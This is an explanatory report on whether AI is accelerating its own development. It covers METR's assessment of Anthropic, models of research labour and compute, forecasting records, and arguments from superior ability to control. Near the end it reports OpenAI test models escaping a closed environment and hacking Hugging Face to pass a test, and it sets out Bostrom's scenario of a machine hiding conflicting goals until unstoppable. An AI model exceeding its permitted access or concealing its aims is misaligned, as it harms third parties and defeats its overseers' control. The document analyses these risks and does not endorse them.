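A broader explanation is that machines improve fastest where they can easily get a lot of relevant experience, either from existing examples or from attempts that a computer can mark. These areas include mathematics, programming, games and most written work. Machines improve more slowly at tasks where each attempt takes a long time, the important cases are rare or people disagree about what a good result is. This rule is rough, because nobody has a way to measure how much relevant experience a task requires, and a broad enough rule can be made to fit almost any failure afterwards.

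### Experiments on transfer

If gains from checkable tasks carry over to other tasks, it will matter less that practice on those other tasks is harder to provide. Two experiments from 2025 tested this on open models. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), Huan, Li and colleagues examined more than 20 models trained to reason. For most of those that did well in mathematics, the gains had not carried over to other domains.

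The researchers then trained the same model on mathematics alone in two ways. The gains carried over well to other tasks when the model learned by reinforcement, from its own attempts, but it often became worse at those tasks when it learned by imitating worked solutions. Transfer therefore depends on the training method as well as on how closely the tasks are related. This is encouraging for defenders of the singularity hypothesis, because leading developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning.

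In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from a Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025), Cheng, Hao and colleagues collected 92,000 checkable problems from six fields. Models improved at mathematics, programming and science even when trained on problems from other fields, but for logic puzzles, simulation problems and questions about tables, they needed training in the field itself. This is probably because the first stage of training includes a great deal of mathematics, code and science, which reinforcement learning then helps models use. Both experiments used models far smaller than today's leading ones, and gains may carry over more in larger models.

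Language models control a robot by writing code, so programming skill should carry over to robot control. In Playground's data on 21 current models, it mostly did, with a rank correlation of 0.81 between programming scores and robot scores. Progress in robot control could therefore have been a by-product of progress in programming.

However, the latest gains were much larger than programming skill predicts. A difference of 400 points on Playground's scale means ten times the odds of success, as it does in chess ratings.

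| Newer model and its predecessor | Average position on programming tests (percentile) | Gain in robot rating | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon, after Gemini 4 Argon | From 64 to 84 | 70 points | 1.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, after GPT-6 Astra | From 79 to 86 | 317 points | 6.2 |

Google's model improved more at programming but much less at controlling robots. Playground also adjusted for differences in general ability and found that GPT-6.2 Astra was still 362 points above the rating its other scores predict. Playground believes that developers have begun to train their models specifically for robots, though public results are not enough to confirm this. If so, programming skill gave the models some initial ability to control robots, but most of the recent jump came from the specific training.

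Gains so far seem to carry over most broadly in the first stage of training, when a model learns from widely varied text and improves at hundreds of written tasks at once. Gains from reinforcement learning seem to carry over mainly to subjects the model already knows well from that text. In robotics, and probably in much professional work, developers add abilities one at a time, although a stronger general model makes each one easier to add. GPT-6 Astra's success on ARC-AGI-3 is the best reason to think that gains carry over more broadly than this, because the games resemble little that people write about. Knowing how much the model had trained on similar tasks would largely settle whether they do.

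Kelly's prediction that no single machine would do everything better than people still holds in December 2026. It has become much less reassuring, because the same few models now lead in mathematics, programming and robot control, and people remain ahead mostly in domains where practice is expensive. Epoch AI sees no limit in principle to training models on every domain, one after another. But if developers have to pay to train each ability separately, machines will keep improving across the board only as long as someone funds that training.

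## AI speeding up AI research, and the share due to computing power, 2025–2026

AI research is one of the abilities that developers pay to train, and progress in it could make the others cheaper to train. I. J. Good based his 1965 argument for an intelligence explosion on this loop, and for sixty years people could argue about it only in theory. In 2025 and 2026 AI models took over much of the programming at the companies that build them, and researchers began to measure whether this was making models improve faster.

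### Lines of code and staff surveys

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers each contributed eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports this figure but calls it "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at the evaluation nonprofit METR, inferred that coding agents had more than doubled the output of a researcher at Anthropic. A simplified version of such a calculation treats research output as the product of coding and other work, each raised to the power of its weight. If coding has a weight of one third, writing eight times as much code doubles output, because 8^(1/3) = 2. Kwa assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues disagree with his modelling.

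Anthropic also surveyed its staff. In a May review, METR (2026) found that one such survey gave little information about the level of risk because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and people are poor at judging how much AI speeds them up. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

Anthropic reported a fourfold productivity gain from its Mythos Preview model. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research objected that this could mean very different things. He argued that a fourfold speed-up of everything employees do, including meetings and thinking, is worth much more than having four times as many employees, because large teams spend time coordinating. Having AI write 90 percent of the code, he wrote, is worth far less than a tenfold speed-up. He guessed that the overall speed-up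 of employees was about 1.55 times.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR investigated from inside Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, with staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal records of test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, including scores for unreleased models. They did not try the unreleased models and had not asked to. Anthropic could refuse requests for data and refused some. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided free use of its models for the work.

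METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported the results on November 5. The published measurement compares how fast scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index rose after October 2025 with how fast they rose from March 2024 to October 2025.

| Basis | Pace since October 2025 (earlier pace = 1) |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
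| Other ways of analysing the same tests | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

Anthropic's models improved at 1.9 times the earlier pace, but the confidence interval for this figure understates the uncertainty. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the interval covers only the error in each model's score and leaves out the choice of models and the assumptions about how difficult the tests are. Most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well. The METR team was not unanimous about the overall judgement.

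The figure of 1.4 is outside the interval. METR's explanations are that the figures for Anthropic's earlier progress may be too low, which would exaggerate the later change, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

Progress may also have been unusually slow during the baseline period. Epoch AI found in April 2026 that ability had been rising two to three times as fast among reasoning models as among others. Anthropic's first reasoning model came out in February 2025, eleven months into METR's nineteen-month baseline. If a company had gained 6 points a year on the Epoch index before that February (the industry's pace without reasoning training) and 14 points a year afterward (the pace with it), its progress would appear to speed up by about half in October 2025 compared with its baseline average, even if nothing changed that month. This is a rough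 calculation from industry figures, but METR also listed an unusually slow earlier rate as a reason its estimate could be too high.

Scores from unreleased models strengthen the case for a lasting change. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the public models alone could be read as showing steady progress except for one sudden jump with Mythos Preview. Adding the internal models raised an earlier estimate of about 1.7 to 1.9 and made a single jump less plausible. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an earlier analysis of Mythos Preview, suggested that the model might be larger than its predecessors, in which case progress would slow again once compute returned to its trend. METR saw the compute records and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration.

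Outsiders cannot check this, because Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public and removed most of the evidence METR considered most informative. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, measurements taken partway through training and an analysis of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said it removed these details because they could help other developers go faster. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence could be interpreted in several ways, so readers have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty.

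METR's access allowed a comparison between Anthropic's public and private accounts of how much AI was speeding up its research. In August, Anthropic said publicly that the speedup had not yet reached a factor of two. Brinsa reports that the private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

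METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration by October 2026. If the pace was 1.9, AI added about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase, and the pace without it would have been about 1.2. Other causes probably played a larger part in late 2025, and one employee said hiring was probably the biggest. Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) adds that METR found no decisive evidence for attributing all of the acceleration to AI. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share.

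### From faster researchers to faster progress

Even a large speed-up in researchers' work gives a smaller speed-up in results, because ideas need testing. For the relationship between the two, Greenblatt proposed the formula

pace of algorithmic progress = (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

Research labour is how fast the staff work, and research compute is the computing power available for experiments, such as small training runs to test a new method. Each is measured as a multiple of its earlier level. If AI makes researchers four times as fast and research compute stays the same, progress becomes 4^0.55, or about 2.1, times as fast. Quadrupling research compute alone makes it 4^0.45, or about 1.9, times as fast. Quadrupling both makes it exactly four times as fast, because the exponents add up to 1.

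Greenblatt attributes about two thirds of AI progress to better algorithms and one third to larger training runs. If four times the labour makes algorithmic progress 2.14 times as fast and nothing else speeds up, overall progress becomes ⅔ × 2.14 + ⅓, or about 1.76, times as fast. To double overall progress, algorithmic progress has to become 2.5 times as fast, which takes 5.3 times the labour.

These answers depend heavily on the exponents, which are Greenblatt's guesses. He considered 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible for labour as well.

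| Exponent of labour | Algorithmic pace with 4 times the labour | Overall pace with 4 times the labour | Labour needed to double the overall pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 21 times |
| 0.55 | 2.1 | 1.8 | 5.3 times |
| 0.7 | 2.6 | 2.1 | 3.7 times |

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, ran this kind of calculation backwards, starting from the doubled pace to estimate how much faster the researchers must be working. Cotra, whose biological anchors had underestimated algorithmic progress, now works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the hidden evidence. To allow for uncertainty about the doubling and AI's share of it, she assumed that algorithms were improving two to three times as fast as before. If labour and compute are equally important, each has an exponent of ½, so the speed-up in labour is the square of the speed-up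 in algorithms, or between four and nine times.

Cotra then raised the estimate to perhaps ten, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months at double the pace, each new improvement takes more work than it did at the start. She compared the result to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside.

This is close to the staff's own estimate. In informal Slack polls in October, they said on average that the best internal model made them about twelve times as fast. METR regarded the polls as very loose evidence. The agreement is also less impressive than it looks, because Cotra's starting range depends heavily on the exponent. An exponent of ½ gives 4–9, while 0.3 gives 10–39 and 0.7 gives 2.7–4.8.

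### Compute for experiments

METR's finding covered training compute but left the compute used for experiments publicly unexamined. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argued that Anthropic almost certainly ran more experiments as well as larger final training runs. If AI lets researchers test ideas faster, the company has a strong incentive to give them more compute for testing.

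In Greenblatt's formula, the benefit of one more unit of research compute is proportional to (labour ÷ compute)^0.55. If labour quadruples while compute stays fixed, each extra unit of compute becomes about 2.1 times as valuable. If the price of compute has not changed, a company gains by buying more until its compute has also quadrupled, when the benefit of another unit returns to its old level.

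In that case labour and compute grow by the same factor, so their shares of the speed-up on a logarithmic scale equal their exponents, 55 percent for labour and 45 percent for compute. Splitting the 80 percent that METR attributed to AI in these proportions leaves 44 percent for AI and moves 36 percent to research compute, so Tadepalli puts AI's share below half.

The weak point is the price of compute, which probably rises with each additional unit because compute used for experiments is not available for training or serving customers, and the world's supply of AI chips grows at a limited rate. The table shows what the formula implies for a company that responds to having four times as much labour by buying compute for as long as it is worth the cost.

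| Price of an extra unit when research compute doubles | Research compute grows | Progress speeds up | Labour's share of the speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 4 times | 4 times | 55% |
| Rises by half | 2.0 times | 2.9 times | 72% |
| Doubles | 1.6 times | 2.7 times | 78% |
| The company cannot buy more | Not at all | 2.1 times | 100% |

If compute gets expensive quickly, most of the speedup is therefore attributed to AI again. Deciding between these cases requires Anthropic's records of how it divided its compute. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers publish measures of compute allocation and of AI's share of research work. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided compute between safety and improving its models, but Anthropic dropped that part midway.

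METR and Tadepalli may also be answering different questions. Suppose AI quadruples labour, the company responds by quadrupling its research compute, and progress becomes four times as fast. Without the extra compute, progress would have been only 2.1 times as fast. Without AI, the company might never have bought the extra compute, and the pace would not have changed. In that case, all of the speed-up depends on AI, and nearly half of it also depends on hardware. METR could reasonably have credited the whole effect to AI. A regulator could reasonably use Tadepalli's split to decide whether limiting research compute would slow progress.

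The distinction matters in practice for Anthropic, whose safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". According to Cotra, a model line crosses it when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and when the cause is plausibly AI rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs. Cotra thinks Anthropic has crossed the threshold, while the company has told investors that it "may imminently meet" it.

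Tadepalli's argument brings hardware back into the forecast in a new role, because research compute affects how fast people and machines find better methods. Moravec asked how much computing power a finished mind needs to run, and the scaling laws relate a model's error to the compute used to train it. By Greenblatt's weights, if research labour, research compute and training compute all grow at the same rate, larger training runs account for one third of progress and experiments for another 30 percent (0.45 × ⅔). Hardware would then account for about 63 percent of progress, though its share is only a third under the usual division into "compute" and "algorithms".

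This makes a pure software explosion, in which AI systems improve themselves on a fixed stock of chips, harder to achieve. With research compute fixed, making algorithmic progress ten times as fast takes 66 times the labour. The old extrapolation from computing power still fails, because extra experiments are worth little without good ideas to test.

It could be harder still. Greenblatt's formula always lets more labour make up for scarce compute, at a worsening rate. In another family of formulas, which economists call CES (constant elasticity of substitution), compute can set a ceiling:

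pace = (0.55 × labour^ρ + 0.45 × compute^ρ)^(1/ρ).

The closer ρ is to zero, the more this behaves like Greenblatt's formula. When ρ is negative, the scarcer input matters more. The results below hold research compute at 1.

| Labour | Greenblatt's formula | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 100 times | 12.6 | 7.5 | 2.2 |
| Unlimited | No limit | 54 | 2.2 |

The three formulas give nearly the same result for four times the labour, so records from 2026 are little help in choosing among them. They give completely different results for what a very large workforce of AI researchers could do with the same chips. Greenblatt limits his formula to increases of less than about thirtyfold.

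There is some historical evidence against the lowest ceiling, since the ratio of compute to researchers has changed by orders of magnitude without either becoming a hard limit. However, if the experiments that matter are those at, say, 1 percent of the size of the largest training run, past growth in compute is weak evidence about what happens when researchers run short of them. The number of such experiments grows only when total compute grows faster than the largest run, and it has changed much less than the ratio of compute to researchers.

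### Whether the loop can sustain itself

Six weeks before METR published, the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam (2026) argued in *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?* that the loop is much too weak for an explosion. He estimated that it would have to be five to ten times as strong just to sustain itself. He accepted that AI already helps to improve AI and expected progress to remain extremely fast by the standards of other technologies. But he argued that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources and that ideas become harder to find, so better AI may be needed just to prevent a slowdown.

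A standard growth model shows what such a number implies. Give the loop a strength s, where 1 is just enough to sustain itself. Progress that comes from more people and chips improves the AI, the better AI adds s times as much progress again, that adds s² and so on. In the long run, the loop multiplies the original pace by

1 + s + s² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − s).

Naam's estimate corresponds to a strength s between 0.1 and 0.2, which would make progress only 11 to 25 percent faster. If s reaches 1, the sum grows without limit and the loop can continue without outside input. This is the same boundary as k = 1 in the growth equation used for Chalmers's and Bostrom's arguments.

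METR's central figures look incompatible with a loop as weak as Naam's. If AI's long-run effect were to raise the pace from 1 to about 1.7, s would be about 0.4, which is well above Naam's range but less than half of what a self-sustaining loop requires.

METR measured the pace over about a year, however, which is too short to distinguish a temporary speedup from an acceleration that keeps going. If each doubling in the quality of algorithms takes twice as much research effort as the last, and AI makes researchers four times as fast but no faster after that, progress will speed up only at first. After two extra doublings, the next one will take four times as much effort, which cancels the gain and returns progress to its old pace.

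Cotra expects AI to speed up researchers more and more as models improve, and says a naive extrapolation of this process reaches superintelligence within a year. She agrees with Naam that ideas get harder to find, which he sees as a reason for the feedback loop to stall. She argues that because progress has kept its pace anyway, AI must already be speeding researchers up by a factor of ten. Her inference depends on METR's doubling being real and on AI having caused most of it.

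The two therefore disagree partly about data. Naam saw no runaway acceleration, and in September there was little public evidence of one. METR's study of internal models has since made some acceleration likely, and many people have changed their minds. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt, for example, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year, and METR's own team had not expected anything substantial.

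The rest of the disagreement is about how research responds to inputs it has never had before, which better measurements of the past year would not settle. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This counts against an early stall, but a company can avoid a bottleneck in research compute for a year by buying more, so the finding is little evidence of how a loop would behave on fixed hardware.

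### AI as the researcher

Both sides' models treat AI mainly as an aid to human researchers. A self-sustaining loop would eventually need AI to do the research itself. According to METR, AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" suggesting this could change soon.

For now, AI mainly helps researchers test ideas faster. Brinsa relays one employee's account that coding a single idea once took up to two days, so some experiments were never run, and that staff now test far more ideas with AI's help. People still have to decide what to try next, even after an experiment with a clean result.

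Newer models help noticeably more than older ones when a person directs them toward a numerical goal. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot experiment in which participants had eight working hours to speed up a program that further trains a model. METR randomly assigned each participant to use either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Random assignment makes this better evidence than a survey, because neither enthusiasm nor the choice of task can explain the difference. The experiment compares only the two models, so it doesn't measure the speed-up over working without AI.

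This result has to be combined with Greenblatt's formula carefully, because research labour in the formula means everything a researcher does, including choosing what to try. If AI makes programming ten times as fast but doesn't speed up choosing and interpreting experiments, and these make up half of the work, the researcher is only 1.8 times as fast overall. To reach Cotra's tenfold speedup, AI has to speed up nearly all of the researcher's work.

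### Acceleration outside tasks with clear answers

METR's estimate of 1.9 is for well-specified tasks, and METR calls their connection to broader ability uncertain. The tests behind the estimate resemble the checkable problems on which reinforcement learning works best. Understanding AI similarly criticizes most AI benchmarks for using self-contained, easily verified tasks, unlike much of what people do at work. A company could therefore double its pace on such tests while speeding up much less elsewhere.

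Even in programming, work that passes a test may not be good enough to use. A summary in METR's *Notes* describes fixes that AI agents wrote for real software projects. The projects' maintainers would have rejected about half of the fixes that passed the automated tests. This is a single observation from March 2026, and the share may have changed since.

For more open-ended work, no record is long enough to show an acceleration. Scores on the Remote Labor Index have risen quickly, but the index has existed for only about a year, and detecting acceleration requires at least two intervals measured in the same way.

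Revenue data go back further and do not depend on tests, since customers pay for whatever they find useful. Todd calculated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eightfold in the part of 2026 he had data for. But most of this acceleration could come from changes in each company's share of the total. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so the total grows faster as Anthropic's share increases. For example, if one company starts with ten times the revenue of another and grows 3.5-fold a year while the smaller one grows tenfold, their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third, even though each company's growth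 rate stays constant.

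## Forecasts of machine dominance and what each argument implies for them

Few people have predicted a date for machine dominance. Most dated forecasts are about human-level or superhuman ability, and some of the best-known early ones were really about computing power.

### The record of the early forecasts

| Forecaster | Prediction | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine, more probably than not, within the twentieth century | Wrong |
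| Moravec, 1988 | Enough computing power for human-level AI before 2010 | Right about the power, by his own estimate of the brain, but no human-level AI followed |
| Vinge, 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030 | Four years left |
| Moravec, 1998 | Human-level AI by 2040 and far greater intelligence by 2050 | Open |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Human-level AI by 2029 and the singularity in 2045 | Open |

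Moravec's first forecast is the most instructive because the hardware half of it came true early. Moravec records that in 2004 Virginia Tech linked 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million and measured more than the 10 trillion operations per second he had estimated in 1988 for a whole brain. The software to match a brain was still missing, as it was with Blue Gene/L the following year.

Kurzweil's 2045 forecast is also based on hardware. He chose the year when, on his curve, newly built computers would have a billion times the power of all human brains combined. Computers could in principle reach that power without gaining any new abilities. His 2029 forecast, which he repeated in 2024, is about ability and looks much more plausible than it did in 2011. If it proves right, he will have been partly lucky, because computing has not become as cheap as he expected and companies' spending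 on training has made up for much of the difference.

### Bold and cautious forecasts since then

The website AI Forecast Ledger (2026) tracks eleven of the most prominent public predictions about AI. Five had come due by September 2026, and four of those had failed. One was the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 prediction that networks would read scans better than radiologists within five years, which led him to advise against training more radiologists. Another was Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The one correct prediction was of a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, where a Google DeepMind system scored 35 points out of 42. These predictions are not a fair sample because they were chosen for their prominence.

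Cautious forecasters did not expect that gold medal. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the forecasts from a 2022 tournament with 169 participants. Some were experts in their fields and others were "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual results of four AI tests.

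| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold medal by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

The four results were not independent, since faster progress in language models raises all four scores, so it is fairer to count the forecasting errors as one large mistake about the pace of AI than as four. If the results had been independent, the chance of all four occurring together would have been about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' numbers and about 1 in 500 by the experts'.

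The superforecasters underestimated AI, but they were not pessimistic about technology in general. They expected machines to remove about 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. Carbon removal requires building large plants, whereas AI improves through training.

Forecasters have continued to make the same kind of error. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted that the best AI system would solve 14 percent of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent on one version of the set.

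Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with eighteen months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated the pace of progress the most, and AI experts had also underestimated it. The leaders of AI companies had slightly overestimated it, as what they expected within six months usually took six to eighteen months.

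Both sides seem to have judged machines' overall ability from one skill or one input. Moravec expected a mind to follow soon after sufficient hardware became cheap. Hinton expected machines that could read scans to replace radiologists, whose job includes much else. The cautious forecasters may have made the opposite inference, taking a program's errors on simple sums in 2022 as a sign that an olympiad medal was more than three years away. Both inferences fail when a machine's abilities are uneven, so the optimists did worst at predicting general minds and the replacement of whole jobs, while the cautious did worst at predicting performance on tests with clear answers.

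### Current forecasts and their definitions

Katja Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey, with 2,778 respondents, is still the largest survey of AI researchers that asked about timing. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) discusses its results. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports earlier polls from 2012 and 2013. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a smaller panel that answered in April and May 2026. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* gives the median from an open online survey, whose respondents probably follow AI closely.

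Two founders of DeepMind have also given near-term estimates for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI). The Free Press Journal reports Demis Hassabis's estimate in *'It's Soon'* (October 2026), and Digg reports Shane Legg's in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026).

| Forecaster | What has to happen | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom's respondents | Machines can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person | 50% by 2040–2050, 90% by 2075 |
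| Grace and colleagues' respondents | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 50% by 2047 |
| The same respondents | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 50% more than 69 years after that |
| Expert panel, spring 2026 | One system beats nine in ten professionals on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost | 80% before 2100; if it happens, median 2050 |
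| AI Futures Project's respondents | AI is better than humans at every cognitive task | Median 2030 |
| Hassabis | A system has the full range of human cognitive abilities | Within two to three years |
| Legg | "Minimal AGI": a system can do the cognitive tasks that people typically can | 65% before 2028 |

The second and third rows contradict each other. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation. Yet asking about occupations instead of tasks moved the median by about seven decades, far more than the gap between the expert panel's forecast and Hassabis's. Researchers' answers also changed quickly, with their median for the every-task question moving from 2060 in 2022 to 2047 a year later.

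The panel's median of 2050 applies only if the event happens this century, which the median expert considers 80 percent likely. Allowing for the chance that it doesn't, the probability is roughly 40 percent by 2050 and about 20 percent by 2039, the panel's lower quartile. The panellists were also predicting when most of them would agree that AGI exists, which could be later than when it is achieved.

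The experts' near-term forecasts are already dated. In the same survey, they predicted the length of software task that AI could complete with 80 percent reliability by the end of 2026, and the median answer was 3.4 hours. Three days before the survey closed, METR credited Anthropic's Mythos Preview with 3.1 hours.

This gives some reason to move the panel's dates forward, but less than it might appear. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* finds that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted 2025's test scores no more accurately than people who expected it later. The Forecasting Research Institute also found almost no correlation between short-run accuracy and views on long-run risk in the 2022 tournament. People can agree about next year's test scores and still disagree about whether progress on those tests leads to general ability.

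The AI Futures Project also graded its own scenario, *AI 2027*, in which AI goes from fully automating programming to superintelligence during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, which would shift this takeoff to between late 2027 and mid-2029. In July they raised the figure to about 75 percent. At that pace, counting from the scenario's publication in April 2025, the takeoff would fall between roughly August 2027 and the end of 2028. Both calculations assume a constant pace, but the forecasters expect slower growth in compute and staff to slow progress and automated research to speed it up.

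A forecast like this is useful because it can turn out to be wrong. In the headline of Croxton (2026), *'I was seriously wrong'*, experts warn that superintelligent AI "may arrive as soon as next year", a claim that would still be true if it arrived in 2060.

### Claims that the singularity has begun

Several technology leaders now treat the singularity as under way rather than as a forecast. Kahn (2026) collects their statements in *Welcome to the singularity*. The founders of the payments company Stripe told investors that the world had entered it on January 1, 2026. Musk declared in January that it had begun, and Hassabis placed humanity in its "foothills".

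Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has changed his position on whether the singularity has arrived. Altman (2025) wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that humanity was already "past the event horizon", but that the 2030s might not be wildly different in the most important ways. In July 2026 he announced that "we're now, like, in the singularity" (ABC News, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived*, 2026). In December he said humanity was only "on the eve of the singularity" (Sanders, *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, 2026). Sanders notes that the term has no agreed threshold.

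In an October lecture to the International Monetary Fund, which he published in *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark defined the singularity more precisely, as AI speeding up science and technology so much that people struggle to keep up. His evidence includes mathematical proofs, drug candidates, robots that run laboratory equipment and a nearly tenfold increase in the code Anthropic's researchers produce.

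These are signs of faster progress in certain fields. Clark quotes Vinge, but the quoted sentence begins with "greater-than-human intelligence" driving progress, which Vinge considered essential. Stripe's new sign-ups rose by 50 percent in a year, and the number of companies founded through its Atlas service more than doubled, but this evidence is even further from what Vinge meant. One can accept all of this and still think that machines are a long way from surpassing people in every domain, let alone running the world.

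### From superior ability to control

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* makes the best-known argument that superior ability leads to dominance. He calls a lead large enough to allow complete control of the world a "decisive strategic advantage". In his scenario, a machine that is very good at AI research improves itself and pulls ahead of its rivals. It then becomes better than people at strategy, persuasion, hacking, inventing technology and making money, each of which can be used to gain the others. If its goals conflict with those of its makers, it has reason to hide this until nobody can stop it.

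Whether one project could dominate depends heavily on how fast machines climb from human level to superintelligence. Suppose the leading project is six months ahead of the second. If the climb takes three months, the leader finishes before its rival starts. If it takes ten years, the rival trails by at most a twentieth of the climb, and other machines and governments can check the leader. Public evidence so far shows no such lead. In November 2026 OpenAI's best model drew level with Anthropic's on the Epoch index within weeks, although the companies' unreleased models may be further apart.

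Defenders also point out that chimpanzees are stronger than people, yet their survival now depends on what people decide. Among people, however, intelligence and power are only loosely related, and power comes largely from offices, money, weapons and allies. Defenders can reply that people differ far less in intelligence from one another than from chimpanzees. That is reasonable, but humans became dominant over tens of thousands of years by cooperating and accumulating knowledge, so intelligence was only part of the cause. But copies of an AI system could also cooperate, and much faster than humans did.

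According to ABC News, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that models it was testing had escaped from a closed environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face, looking for models and data that would help them complete the test. The models had the skill to break in and were willing to exceed the limits their developers had set, but their aim was to pass a test, which is very far from governing anything.

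Machines could also gain control without force, if people gradually let them make the decisions. Almost all of the 350 foreign policy experts in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways* agreed that AI companies are already gaining power relative to the public sector. But people own and manage those companies, so this is a shift of power between people rather than to machines.

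Altman now doubts that ability and control can be kept separate indefinitely. Sanders quotes him as saying that things people cannot understand "may also be harder for us to control", and he wants governments to limit how intelligent AI may become relative to people. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a recent survey favour slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. If governments imposed such limits, the chain could break before its last step.

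### Institutions, physical work and demand

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society. But they think people and organisations, which change slowly, will set the pace of that transformation. For example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years. They do not consider such obstacles permanent, and ask whether computer simulations or new rules could shorten the trials.

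Two of them, Narayanan and Kapoor, had made a stronger version of the argument in 2025 in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compared AI to electricity and the internet, and argued that adoption lags decades behind invention in fields where mistakes are dangerous.

New companies can avoid some of this delay because they have no old habits to change. Kahn cites an analysis that found 20 percent more one-person firms since 2025, while the number of larger new firms stayed about the same, probably because AI agents do work that once required employees. One-person firms are a small part of the economy, but if they keep taking customers from older companies, the economy can change without those companies reforming.

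The argument from slow institutions has a more serious weakness, which is that it applies only to AI that people choose to adopt. A hospital needs approval to use an AI doctor, but a machine could break into computer networks without approval. Slow institutions are therefore better evidence against a rapid handover of decisions to machines than against the kind of takeover Bostrom describes. The need for physical work limits both, because a machine running the world would need power stations, chip factories and repairs.

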